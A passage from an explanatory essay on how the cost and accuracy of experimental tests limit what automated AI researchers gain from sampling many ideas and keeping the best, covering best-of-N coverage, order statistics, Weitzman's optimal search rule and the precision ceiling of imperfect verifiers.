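# How the cost of testing ideas limits what automated AI researchers gain from sampling many and keeping the best

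## What does it mean to buy better research by sampling many ideas and keeping the best?

An automated AI researcher is a software system, built around a large language model, that does part or all of the work of machine-learning research. It proposes a change to a model's design or training, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides whether to keep the change. A language model can write out thousands of ideas for little money, but testing them costs far more because each test often requires training a model.

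Language models can propose answers cheaply, so a standard way to get better results from them is to ask for many answers to the same problem and keep the best one. This is usually called "repeated sampling" or "best-of-N". It works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same request vary.

The *generator* is the model that proposes *candidates*, which can be answers to an arithmetic problem, programs or research ideas. The *verifier* scores the candidates, and it can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model acting as judge, or an experiment. In research, the generator might suggest a thousand changes to a training recipe, and the verifier might train a small model with each change. The researcher would then adopt the change that scored best.

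### Coverage and selection

Sampling many candidates achieves nothing unless a good one turns up and the verifier then picks it. Iyengar, a researcher at Microsoft Research India, writes this as a product in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026):

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of being correct, then $N$ independent attempts have coverage $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p$ = 1%, coverage is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500.

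Real coverage rises more slowly than that, because problems differ in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had several models attempt each of a set of mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times. Iyengar reanalysed the attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a sample of 128 word problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the model solves a problem on 27% of attempts, which would put coverage at 96% after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

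Still, a problem the model almost never solves can be solved with enough attempts. Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.44% after 10,000, so someone with the answer key could have picked out a correct answer to nearly every problem from this small model's attempts.

Without the answer key, some other method has to pick which attempt to submit. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, which submits the most common final answer. They also tried a reward model, a second model that scores answers, both to pick the top-scoring answer and to weight the vote. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts improved the results of these three methods by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar similarly reports that majority voting stays near 43% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reaches 98%. Dividing 43%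 by 98% gives the selection term in the formula, about 0.44, which means that majority voting picks a correct answer less than half the time when there is one among the attempts.

Voting stalls because taking more attempts only gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model produces most often. If that answer is wrong, taking ten thousand attempts instead of a hundred won't help, and a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will not win the vote.

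Brown and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. They read 105 worked solutions that ended in the right answer and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including most of those from problems that the model rarely got right. So the solutions contained evidence that a better verifier could use, and the selectors they tried missed it.

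The results are quite different when an automatic checker exists. SWE-bench Lite is a collection of real bug reports from software projects, and each project's own tests check the proposed fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, solved 15.9% of these with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Nearly all the extra coverage became extra success, although software tests are sometimes wrong too, which limits what more sampling can achieve.

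All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are out of date. I expect the pattern to hold for newer models because it follows from the formula. Extra samples raise coverage, but higher coverage improves results only with a good verifier.

### What makes a candidate easy to check

How good a verifier can be depends a lot on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties of a task that is easy to verify:

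1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The list also applies to selection, which involves no training. Speed and scale determine how many candidates a verifier can check, and noise determines how often the top-scoring candidate is really the best. Wei also notes that some tasks take much longer to check than to propose. Someone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

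A formal proof is close to the ideal case. Mathematicians write such proofs in a language like Lean, and a computer program checks that every step follows. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for this and reports that a typical check takes well under a second, even with thousands of candidates in parallel. Truth is objective once someone has fixed the formal statement. Noise is low, but a file can compile without proving the intended theorem, for instance because it contains a placeholder where a step should be or proves a weaker statement. The service therefore also compares each proof with the intended statement. A proof checker doesn't provide a continuous reward, since it returns only pass or fail.

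Even these checks take time in bulk. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write proofs. Scoring each batch of 1,024 candidates took 64 Lean processes about 420 seconds, around 40% of the time for a training step. With all 64 running, that still averages less than half a second per candidate.

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into an adjustment of a model's internal weights. AdamW has long been the default for training language models, and researchers regularly propose replacements that they say train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster. A language model could write a plausible new optimizer in a few minutes. Checking whether it beats AdamW requires training models with each, tuning both fairly, and comparing the final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

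The loss is a continuous reward, so the optimizer does better than the proof on that property, but it is far slower to check. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimizers, which took about 2,900 trained models and roughly 30,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of one AI accelerator chip). That averages about 2,700 GPU-hours per optimizer, much of it for tuning, and their largest model had only 720 million parameters. Money limits how many of these checks can run at once, because running them in parallel takes more chips.

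Noise is also a serious problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) reran ten of the competing methods against a carefully tuned AdamW. No speedup exceeded 1.4 times in models of up to about half a billion parameters, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe makes that baseline up to twice as fast. A researcher who compares a new optimizer with the untuned recipe can therefore measure a speedup of up to two times that has nothing to do with the new idea. Stopping runs early to save money is risky because the ranking of two optimizers can change late in training.

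Even an objective comparison of two ideas can depend on the experimental setup. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Muon beats another called MARS, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's group attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of data in each training step. Both results may be right for their own settings. If so, which optimizer is better depends on the size of the model and how people train it.

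### Two kinds of compute, and the quality of a researcher

Writing down an optimizer and testing it use different kinds of compute. *Inference compute* runs trained models, in this case to propose and judge ideas. *Experiment compute* trains and evaluates models to test those ideas. The same split exists outside machine learning. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a paper on automating the design of databases and other data systems, points out that a single round of benchmarks can take hours and a whole research campaign weeks, however quickly the model writes its designs.

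In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final training run as the last step of a long process. Before it, companies run experiments at various scales, test which ideas work and train models that they never release. People discussing AI spending tend to overlook these earlier steps because they divide compute into "training" and "inference" and picture training as one enormous run.

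*Researcher quality* can then be defined fairly exactly as the expected true value of the ideas that a researcher, human or AI, adopts for a given experiment budget. The definition uses true value because the score that got an idea adopted may be too high. The budget counts only experiments, so a researcher can benefit from thinking longer about what to run without using any of it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark along these lines. The model under test designs experiments for eight machine-learning problems and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, implements them. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The model's own tokens do not count toward the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much compute the model and a human expert need to reach the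 same result, rather than comparing their results at the same compute. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach some score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

The best model Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got a multiplier of 2.3 over the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So a better researcher gets more out of the same chips. How far this extends to more expensive research is unclear, because they deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback.

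### What extra inference can do

With experiment compute held fixed, there are three ways to spend more on inference.

The obvious way to get a better result is to propose more candidates. On a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues raised the share that Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google, solved at least once from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But that gain requires running the verifier 10,000 times per problem. This is practical when the verifier is a handful of test cases, but when it is a training run, most of the extra candidates will never be tested.

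Another option is to propose better candidates, by using a stronger model, letting it reason for longer or giving it the results of earlier experiments. This raises the chance that each candidate is good and needs no additional tests. When inference compute is limited, there is a trade-off between more candidates and better ones. At equal inference compute, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct always reached higher coverage on MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version because it could make more attempts, but the larger model almost always did better on the programming problems. Their comparison did not count the resources used for verification. If each check required substantial resources, the balance should move toward fewer, better candidates.

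Finally, a model can judge the candidates before anyone tests them, so that the limited tests go to the most promising ones. In a small demonstration, Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict whether the proof checker Lean would accept a proof, and used the predictions to decide which candidate to check first. On the ProofNet benchmark, where valid proofs are rare, they looked at groups of attempts known to contain at least one valid proof. With one Lean check per group, the predicted ordering found a valid proof in 57.2% of groups, compared with 47.9% for a random ordering. With two checks, the figures were 72.3% and 63.2%.

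Whether a model can do the same for research ideas is much less certain. A proof can be checked from its text alone, but the value of a training idea depends on what happens when someone trains with it. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ideas from AI systems lose more of their apparent quality when implemented than human ideas do, which suggests that how good an idea looks before testing is a weak guide to how well it will work.

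The main question is how much extra inference compute can improve the ideas a researcher adopts when experiment compute allows only a limited number of full tests. A full test is an experiment at the scale where a result has to hold.

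## How much does the best of many ideas improve when every test is accurate but costly?

Suppose a full test measures an idea's true quality exactly. Real tests are imperfect, but a researcher with perfect tests would always pick the best idea tested. The gain from sampling many ideas would then depend only on how many the budget covers and how much they differ in quality.

### The expected best of n ideas

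If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, most ideas are close to average and very good or very bad ones are rare. For example, the ideas might be proposed changes to a training recipe, each measured by the share of training compute it saves. If the average change saves nothing and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2%, then a change that saves 4% is two standard deviations above average.

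Let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that a single idea is less than $x$ standard deviations above average. The best of $n$ independent ideas is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, and the chance of that is $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best idea, $n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The expected best is the average of $x$ under that density:

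$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general version of this integral, for a draw of any rank. The integral has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ as a close approximation to the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, for any $n$ from 2 to 100 million.

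If ideas have average quality $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the researcher ends up with an idea of expected quality $\mu + s\,m_n$.

| Ideas tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Gain over the row above | Compute saved in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 7.7% |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above it but adds less to the saving. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 raises the saving from 5.0% to 7.7%.

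The best idea improves slowly as more are tested, because each further step up in quality is much rarer than the last. Chen and Tyler (1999) showed that the expected best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is very near the point that a fraction $0.5264^{1/n}$ of all draws fall below. That point marks the top 6% for 10 ideas and the top 0.6% for 100, so testing ten times as many ideas finds one that is about ten times as rare but only a little better. About one idea in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, one in 32,000 is more than four above, and one in 3.5 million is more than five above. Going from three to four therefore takes 43 times as many ideas, and going from four to five takes 110 times as many.

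The height of the bell curve falls in proportion to $e^{-x^2/2}$. Setting $n\,e^{-x^2/2}$ equal to 1 and solving for $x$ gives $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a rule of thumb for the expected best of $n$ draws, in standard deviations. The rule explains how the best draw grows with $n$, but its values are too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four draws it gives 1.67 when the true figure is 1.03. Even at 10,000 draws it gives 4.29 instead of 3.85.

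### What a fixed budget buys

If proposing an idea costs $g$ and testing it costs $v$, a budget $B$ pays for

$$n = \frac{B}{g+v}$$

ideas. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, set up automated research in nearly the same way. They look for the highest-scoring idea subject to a limit on the summed cost of all the tests, and allow the cost to differ between ideas. They leave the cost of proposing out of the limit because testing costs far more.

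Suppose an automated researcher has a budget of 6,500 GPU-hours. Each test takes 65 GPU-hours, which is plausible for a modest training experiment. Each proposal takes 1 GPU-hour, which is generous because it allows a lot of reasoning about the idea.

| | Cost to propose | Cost to test | Ideas tested | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 65 | 98 | 2.50 |
| Free proposals | 0 | 65 | 100 | 2.51 |
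| Tests ten times cheaper | 1 | 6.5 | 867 | 3.20 |
| Both | 0 | 6.5 | 1,000 | 3.24 |

Making proposals free allows two more tests, which raises the expected best by 0.007 standard deviations. In the training example, this saves about another 0.015% of compute. Making tests ten times cheaper raises the expected best by 0.70 standard deviations and saves about another 1.4% of compute, roughly a hundred times as much.

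Free proposals can multiply $n$ by at most $(g+v)/v$, which here is 66/65. This is equivalent to a 1.5% larger budget, however good or fast the generator becomes. Doubling the budget, by comparison, would raise the expected best by 0.24.

The result reverses when tests take little compute. If a test takes 0.01 GPU-hours and a proposal still takes 1, the same budget covers about 6,400 ideas. Proposals that took no compute would raise that to 650,000, and the expected best would rise from about 3.7 to 4.8. Formal proofs are closer to this case because checking one is quick. So reducing the compute used for inference can improve the expected best a lot or hardly at all, depending on the ratio of $g$ to $v$.

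### Thin and heavy tails

The quality of ideas may not follow a normal distribution, and the value of extra tests depends heavily on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how common extremely good ideas are. Ideas much better than the current best are very rare if the tail is thin but turn up now and then if it is heavy.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that for almost any distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of the first $K$ is about $1/K$. This is because every draw is equally likely to be the best. After 100 tests, the next one has about a 1% chance of producing a new best idea, whether the distribution's tail is thin or heavy.

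How much a new best idea improves on the old one depends on the upper tail of the distribution of idea quality. With a normal distribution, an idea that beats the best of 100 does so by about 0.36 standard deviations on average. The next idea has about a 1 in 100 chance of doing this, so one more test has an expected gain of about 0.0036 standard deviations. With an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $e^{-x}$, a new best beats the old one by one standard deviation on average, however many ideas have been tested. With a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as $x^{-\beta}$, and if $\beta$ is 3, a new best is on average 50% better than the old one. With a uniform distribution, which has an upper limit, a new best covers on average half of the remaining distance to that limit.

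Here is the budget example again for all four distributions, in standard deviations above the average idea.

| Distribution of idea quality | How the best grows with n | Starting point (98 ideas) | Free proposals (100) | Tests ten times cheaper (867) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | levels off at the limit | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Normal | about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Exponential | about $\ln n$ | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
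| Pareto, $\beta = 3$ | about $n^{1/3}$ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

Making proposals free allows only two extra tests in a hundred, which is too few to matter under any of these distributions, even one with a heavy tail. A heavy tail does make cheaper tests much more valuable. If the quality of machine-learning ideas has a Pareto tail, a lab that can test ten times as many ideas ends up with a best idea more than twice as far above average. If quality has a hard limit and a hundred tests already come close to it, the lab gains almost nothing from the extra tests.

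There is little direct evidence on whether the gains from machine-learning ideas have a thin or heavy tail. Hu and Tang measured the effects of changes that language models proposed to their own written instructions. The effects skewed towards harm, with occasional disastrous changes and no comparable run of huge successes, which points to a thin upper tail. But these were prompt edits by small models, and changes to how models train could behave differently. The modest speedups that Wen and colleagues measured for new optimizers also fit a thin tail, but ten methods are too few to show much about rare events. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the kind of rare, very large success that a heavy tail would produce.

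### Combining ideas, and the limit on processing them

Ideas can also be combined, and Jones asks whether the rapid growth in the number of combinations could make up for a thin tail. He treats each idea as a recipe that includes or leaves out each of $N$ ingredients, which gives $2^N$ recipes, each with its own independent quality. If quality is normally distributed, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, at half the rate. Earlier work by the economist Samuel Kortum needed a Pareto tail to get exponential growth because he assumed that the number of draws grew only exponentially.

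Jones finds support for thin tails in the record of innovation. If ideas came from a Pareto distribution, each valuable new idea would bring a large improvement, and a constant flow of such ideas would sustain steady growth. With a thin tail, each improvement is small, so steady growth needs a rising flow. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. This evidence is indirect and concerns whole economies, and Teng, in a later paper on recombination, describes the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth as thin.

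Jones counts only recipes that researchers have evaluated, which is the important detail for an automated researcher. If each ingredient is a training trick that a lab can switch on or off, and each combination needs its own test, the 98 tests in the example cover every combination of six tricks (64 recipes) but not of seven (128). Cutting the compute per test to a tenth extends this to nine tricks. Testing every combination of twenty would take about a million tests and 68 million GPU-hours. A language model could list all of those combinations with very little compute, but the lab would still have to test them to find the best one. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that researchers evaluate all the recipes from a growing stock of ingredients, so the number of evaluations has to grow much faster than exponentially.

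Jones assumes that the quality of each combination of tricks is unrelated to the quality of the others, which is the hardest case for testing. Real tricks are probably easier to test. If their effects add up, a lab can test each trick once and combine the ones that help, which takes twenty tests instead of a million.

The idea that testing is the scarce step is older than language models. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when an agricultural station cross-pollinates plant varieties. It concludes that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing abundant potential ideas into usable form. Jones recalls an objection that George Akerlof raised at an early seminar by Paul Romer, another economist who worked on combinations of ideas. Akerlof granted that the number of combinations was huge, but asked, "aren't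 most of them like chicken ice cream!" A generator that produces mostly bad combinations adds a testing cost for each idea and little benefit. Weitzman's claim is about whole economies and doesn't measure any particular field, but the budget formula gives the same result whenever $v$ is much larger than $g$.

### When to stop testing

So far we have assumed a fixed budget, but a lab also has to decide how much testing is worthwhile. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem exactly in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his version, Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, paying a known fee for each, and she keeps only the best reward.

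The solution gives each box a "reservation price" $z$. Without delays or interest, $z$ is the value at which the expected gain from opening the box exactly equals the fee $c$:

$$c = E\big[\max(X - z,\, 0)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the unknown reward. Pandora should next open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

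Suppose a lab wants to reduce the compute needed for a planned training run of 325,000 GPU-hours. As before, ideas save 0% on average with a standard deviation of 2%, so one standard deviation is 6,500 GPU-hours. A test takes 65 GPU-hours, or 0.01 standard deviations. For a normal distribution the equation becomes $0.01 = \varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))$, which gives $z \approx 1.94$. The lab should therefore stop at the first idea that saves at least 3.9%. About one idea in 38 is that good, so the search takes 38 tests on average, or about 2,500 GPU-hours.

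If the third idea tested is 2.5 standard deviations above average, the lab should stop, because the expected gain from a fourth test would be only 0.002 standard deviations, a fifth of the test's cost. Weitzman also shows that, with an unlimited supply of similar boxes, $z$ equals the expected value of the whole search after subtracting the cost of the tests. Here $z$ is about 12,600 GPU-hours.

If the planned run is ten times larger, the test costs the same but is ten times cheaper relative to the possible savings, so $z$ rises to about 2.72 and the search takes about 300 tests on average. A lab that plans a bigger training run should therefore test more ideas and accept only better ones.

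Weitzman's rule is also useful when ideas differ. In his example, a company can research two ways to make a product more cheaply but will use only one. The alpha process costs 15 to research and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 to research and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Ignoring interest and delays, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone 28. Yet omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70, so the company should research omega first. The expected value is then 78, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha. With the interest and delays that Weitzman includes, starting with omega is still better, with an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9.

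*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that starting with the riskier box gives more information about what to do next. If the company starts with alpha, it will go on to research omega whatever it finds. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of finding the 240, in which case it can skip alpha and save 15. A researcher can always throw away a bad result, so the low end of the distribution doesn't affect the order of testing, and an idea with a small chance of a large payoff should often be tested early.

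When every success is worth the same, the rule simplifies to testing next the idea with the highest chance of success per GPU-hour of testing. An idea with a 1% chance that takes 10 GPU-hours to test should come before one with a 5% chance that takes 65.

The ordering no longer holds when there is a hard limit on the number of tests. Weitzman notes that if the company can afford to research only one process, it should choose alpha. Under such a limit, a lab first has to decide which ideas to include, and he offers no simple rule for that. Many research budgets are limits of this kind.

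### What the calculation leaves out

Independent draws from a fixed distribution describe research poorly in at least one way, because researchers learn from their results. Weitzman listed such learning among the things his model leaves out, along with parallel tests and the option of abandoning a project halfway. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, extended Weitzman's rule to a searcher who learns about the alternatives during the search, and found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

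A lab gains much more from its tests when it builds on earlier successes. Suppose it runs 100 tests in ten rounds of ten, and each round tests changes to the best recipe so far. If the average change is neutral and gains add up, each round gains 1.54 standard deviations, for a total of 15.4, compared with 2.51 from testing all 100 at once. With rounds of ten, the total gain is proportional to the number of tests, so cheaper tests are worth even more than in the one-shot calculation, while free proposals would still allow only 1.5% more tests.

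That calculation optimistically assumes that improving the recipe is as easy in the tenth round as in the first. Suppose instead that the average change makes the current recipe worse by two standard deviations, and the lab keeps the old recipe whenever nothing beats it. Ten rounds of ten changes then gain about 0.8 standard deviations in total, and one round of 100 gains about 0.5. Hu and Tang's results suggest that later rounds may be harder. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but afterwards only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the version they replaced.

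Choi and colleagues built AIM, a system that bases later ideas on earlier results. It refines high-scoring ideas, combines ideas, repairs failures and sometimes starts a new direction. On a task of speeding up a piece of model code, the full system scored 90.5%. When they removed the part that groups and ranks ideas using past results, the score fell to 85.9%. This result, from one task, suggests that a system can achieve more with the same number of tests if it learns from them.

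Draws from one model may also be less independent than the formula assumes. A hundred proposals might contain only twenty distinct approaches. Choi and colleagues analyse a case where one research direction in every $b$ is close to the best available, but nobody knows which. Trying $b \ln(1/\delta)$ distinct directions is enough to find a good one with probability $1-\delta$. If one direction in 20 is good, about 14 directions are enough for a 50% chance and 60 for a 95% chance. If each of the 98 tests in the budget example tried a different direction, they would give a 95% chance as long as at least one direction in about 33 is good. A better generator helps here by proposing fewer near-duplicates, so the same number of tests covers more directions.

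The largest omission from this analysis is that more compute could produce better proposals. In the expression $\mu + s\,m_n$, eliminating the compute used for proposals barely changes $m_n$, but letting the generator think longer might raise the average $\mu$ or the spread $s$. If the lab uses 10 GPU-hours on each proposal instead of 1, the number of tests falls from 98 to 86 and the expected best falls by about 0.05 standard deviations, so the extra thinking is worthwhile if it improves the average idea by more than that. Using 65 GPU-hours per proposal, as much as on the test, halves the number of tests and lowers the expected best by about 0.25 standard deviations.

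Raising the average quality of ideas by 0.7 standard deviations would help as much as making tests ten times cheaper. So would widening the spread by 28%, because the researcher keeps only the best result. Whether more inference can do either has to be tested. When Hu and Tang used stronger models to propose rewrites, the share of helpful rewrites and the average effect changed little, though the strongest of these models was still small by current standards.

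## What happens when the test makes mistakes?

Most real tests sometimes reject good ideas or accept bad ones. If a test rejects some good ideas, the researcher needs more candidates to find a good one that passes. But testing more candidates doesn't stop the researcher from adopting a bad idea that the test wrongly accepts.

### The precision ceiling

Consider a test that returns only pass or fail, such as a suite of software tests. A fraction $p$ of candidates are good. A good candidate passes with probability $\tau$ and a bad one with probability $f$. A random candidate is then good and passes with probability $a = \tau p$, and it passes at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. (Here $s$ is a pass rate, not the spread of idea quality.)

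The researcher tests $N$ candidates and adopts a random one of those that pass. At least one passes with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Any candidate that passes is good with probability $a/s$, however many others pass, because the candidates are independent. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar derived as the basis for a budget planner:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

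As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches $a/s$. This limit is the *precision ceiling*.

Suppose 5% of candidates are good, and the test accepts 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 50 good ones pass, along with 95 of the 950 bad ones. Only 45 of the 140 that pass are good, so the chance that a candidate picked from them is good is at most 32%, however many are sampled. If the test accepts 1% of bad candidates instead, about 10 bad ones pass and the limit rises to 83%.

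| Candidates tested | Test accepts 10% of bad candidates | Accepts 1% | Accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 30.6% | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 32.1% | 82.6% | 100% |

With the least accurate test, increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 adds 1.5 percentage points. Making the test stricter about bad candidates adds 50 percentage points at the same number of candidates.

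The ceiling can also be written as

$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{\tau}}$$

so it depends on how many bad candidates there are for each good one, and on how much more often good ones pass. This means that a better generator can raise the ceiling even though more candidates can't. If 10% of candidates are good instead of 5%, the ceiling for the least accurate test rises from 32% to 50%. If only 1% are good, it falls to 8%. Missing good candidates is much less harmful. A test that accepts only 45% of good ideas but never accepts a bad one still has a ceiling of 100%, and the researcher simply needs about twice as many candidates.

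Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same limit from a different direction. They treat selection as a problem of turning the distribution of answers a model produces into the distribution of correct answers. When the generator covers the correct answers well, a procedure that keeps sampling until something passes falls short of perfect success by

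$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p\,(\tau-f)}{s}\right)$$

In the example this is 68%, which leaves the same 32%. More coverage does not reduce the shortfall. The procedure draws $1/s$ candidates on average, which is about 7 with the test that accepts 10% of bad candidates and 18 with the test that accepts 1%.

### When a false success does harm

The formula counts adopting a bad idea and finding nothing as equal failures. In research, adopting a bad idea is usually worse, because the lab then trains a worse model, whereas if it finds nothing it keeps its current training recipe.

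Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured what happens when false successes are penalized. They had models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and kept the first solution that passed the benchmark's own tests. A much larger set of tests then checked whether that solution was correct. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that had passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing earned 0. The score did not include a penalty for compute.

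The best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong solution lost 4 points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

The best number of attempts is low because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard problems, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 50% of candidates are good for half the problems and 1% for the other half, and the test accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The average score is then highest, at 0.23, with three attempts per problem, and slightly negative with unlimited attempts.

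This result depends on the penalty, because without one the formula never predicts that more attempts reduce success. Stroebl and colleagues also found that for some model families, such as Code Llama, false successes grew slowly with more attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher, especially with small penalties. They could not explain the difference.

A lab can use the same reasoning to decide whether to adopt a candidate that passes. With a ceiling of 32%, adopting it is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad idea is less than about half the benefit from a good one. With a ceiling of 83%, adopting it is worthwhile even if the harm is four times the benefit.

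A better generator can also make the same test less accurate. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, and 31% of wrong solutions from GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. Stronger models still did better overall because they wrote fewer wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that in many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Even so, a lab that upgrades its generator should measure its tests' accuracy again.

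### Testing the same candidate again

Repeating the test and taking a majority vote greatly reduces mistakes if the errors are independent. In the first example, three independent tests per candidate would accept 97% of good ideas and 2.8% of bad ones, which raises the ceiling from 32% to 65%. Nine tests would raise it to 98%.

But errors in repeated tests are often correlated. Suppose the 10% of bad ideas that pass do so every time, because they exploit a weakness in the test. Then a thousand repeats give the same result as one, and the ceiling stays at 32%.

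Repeating the test can even lower the ceiling. In an example by Iyengar, 40% of answers are right. The judge always accepts 90% of the right answers and never accepts the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are more convincing, and the judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of them on any call. It has a 5% chance of accepting each of the other wrong answers. With one call per answer, the ceiling is 56%. A majority vote over many calls accepts all of the convincing wrong answers, because each call is more likely than not to accept them, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

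More calls lower the ceiling exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. If the vote accepts more wrong answers but also more right ones, the ceiling may not fall.

Iyengar tested this with eight language models acting as judges of answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. So it is hard to tell whether repeated votes will help without measuring how much the judges' mistakes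 overlap.

Training experiments have the same problem. Rerunning an experiment with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the data order, averages out luck. It does not correct a badly tuned baseline, such as the widely copied AdamW recipe that Wen and colleagues improved, because every rerun uses the same poor settings.

### Graded scores

Most machine-learning experiments return a number, such as a loss or a benchmark score, so the researcher can rank candidates and adopt the one with the best score. *Verifier accuracy*, written $r$, is the correlation between candidates' scores and their true quality. It is 1 for an exact test and 0 for a test that carries no information.

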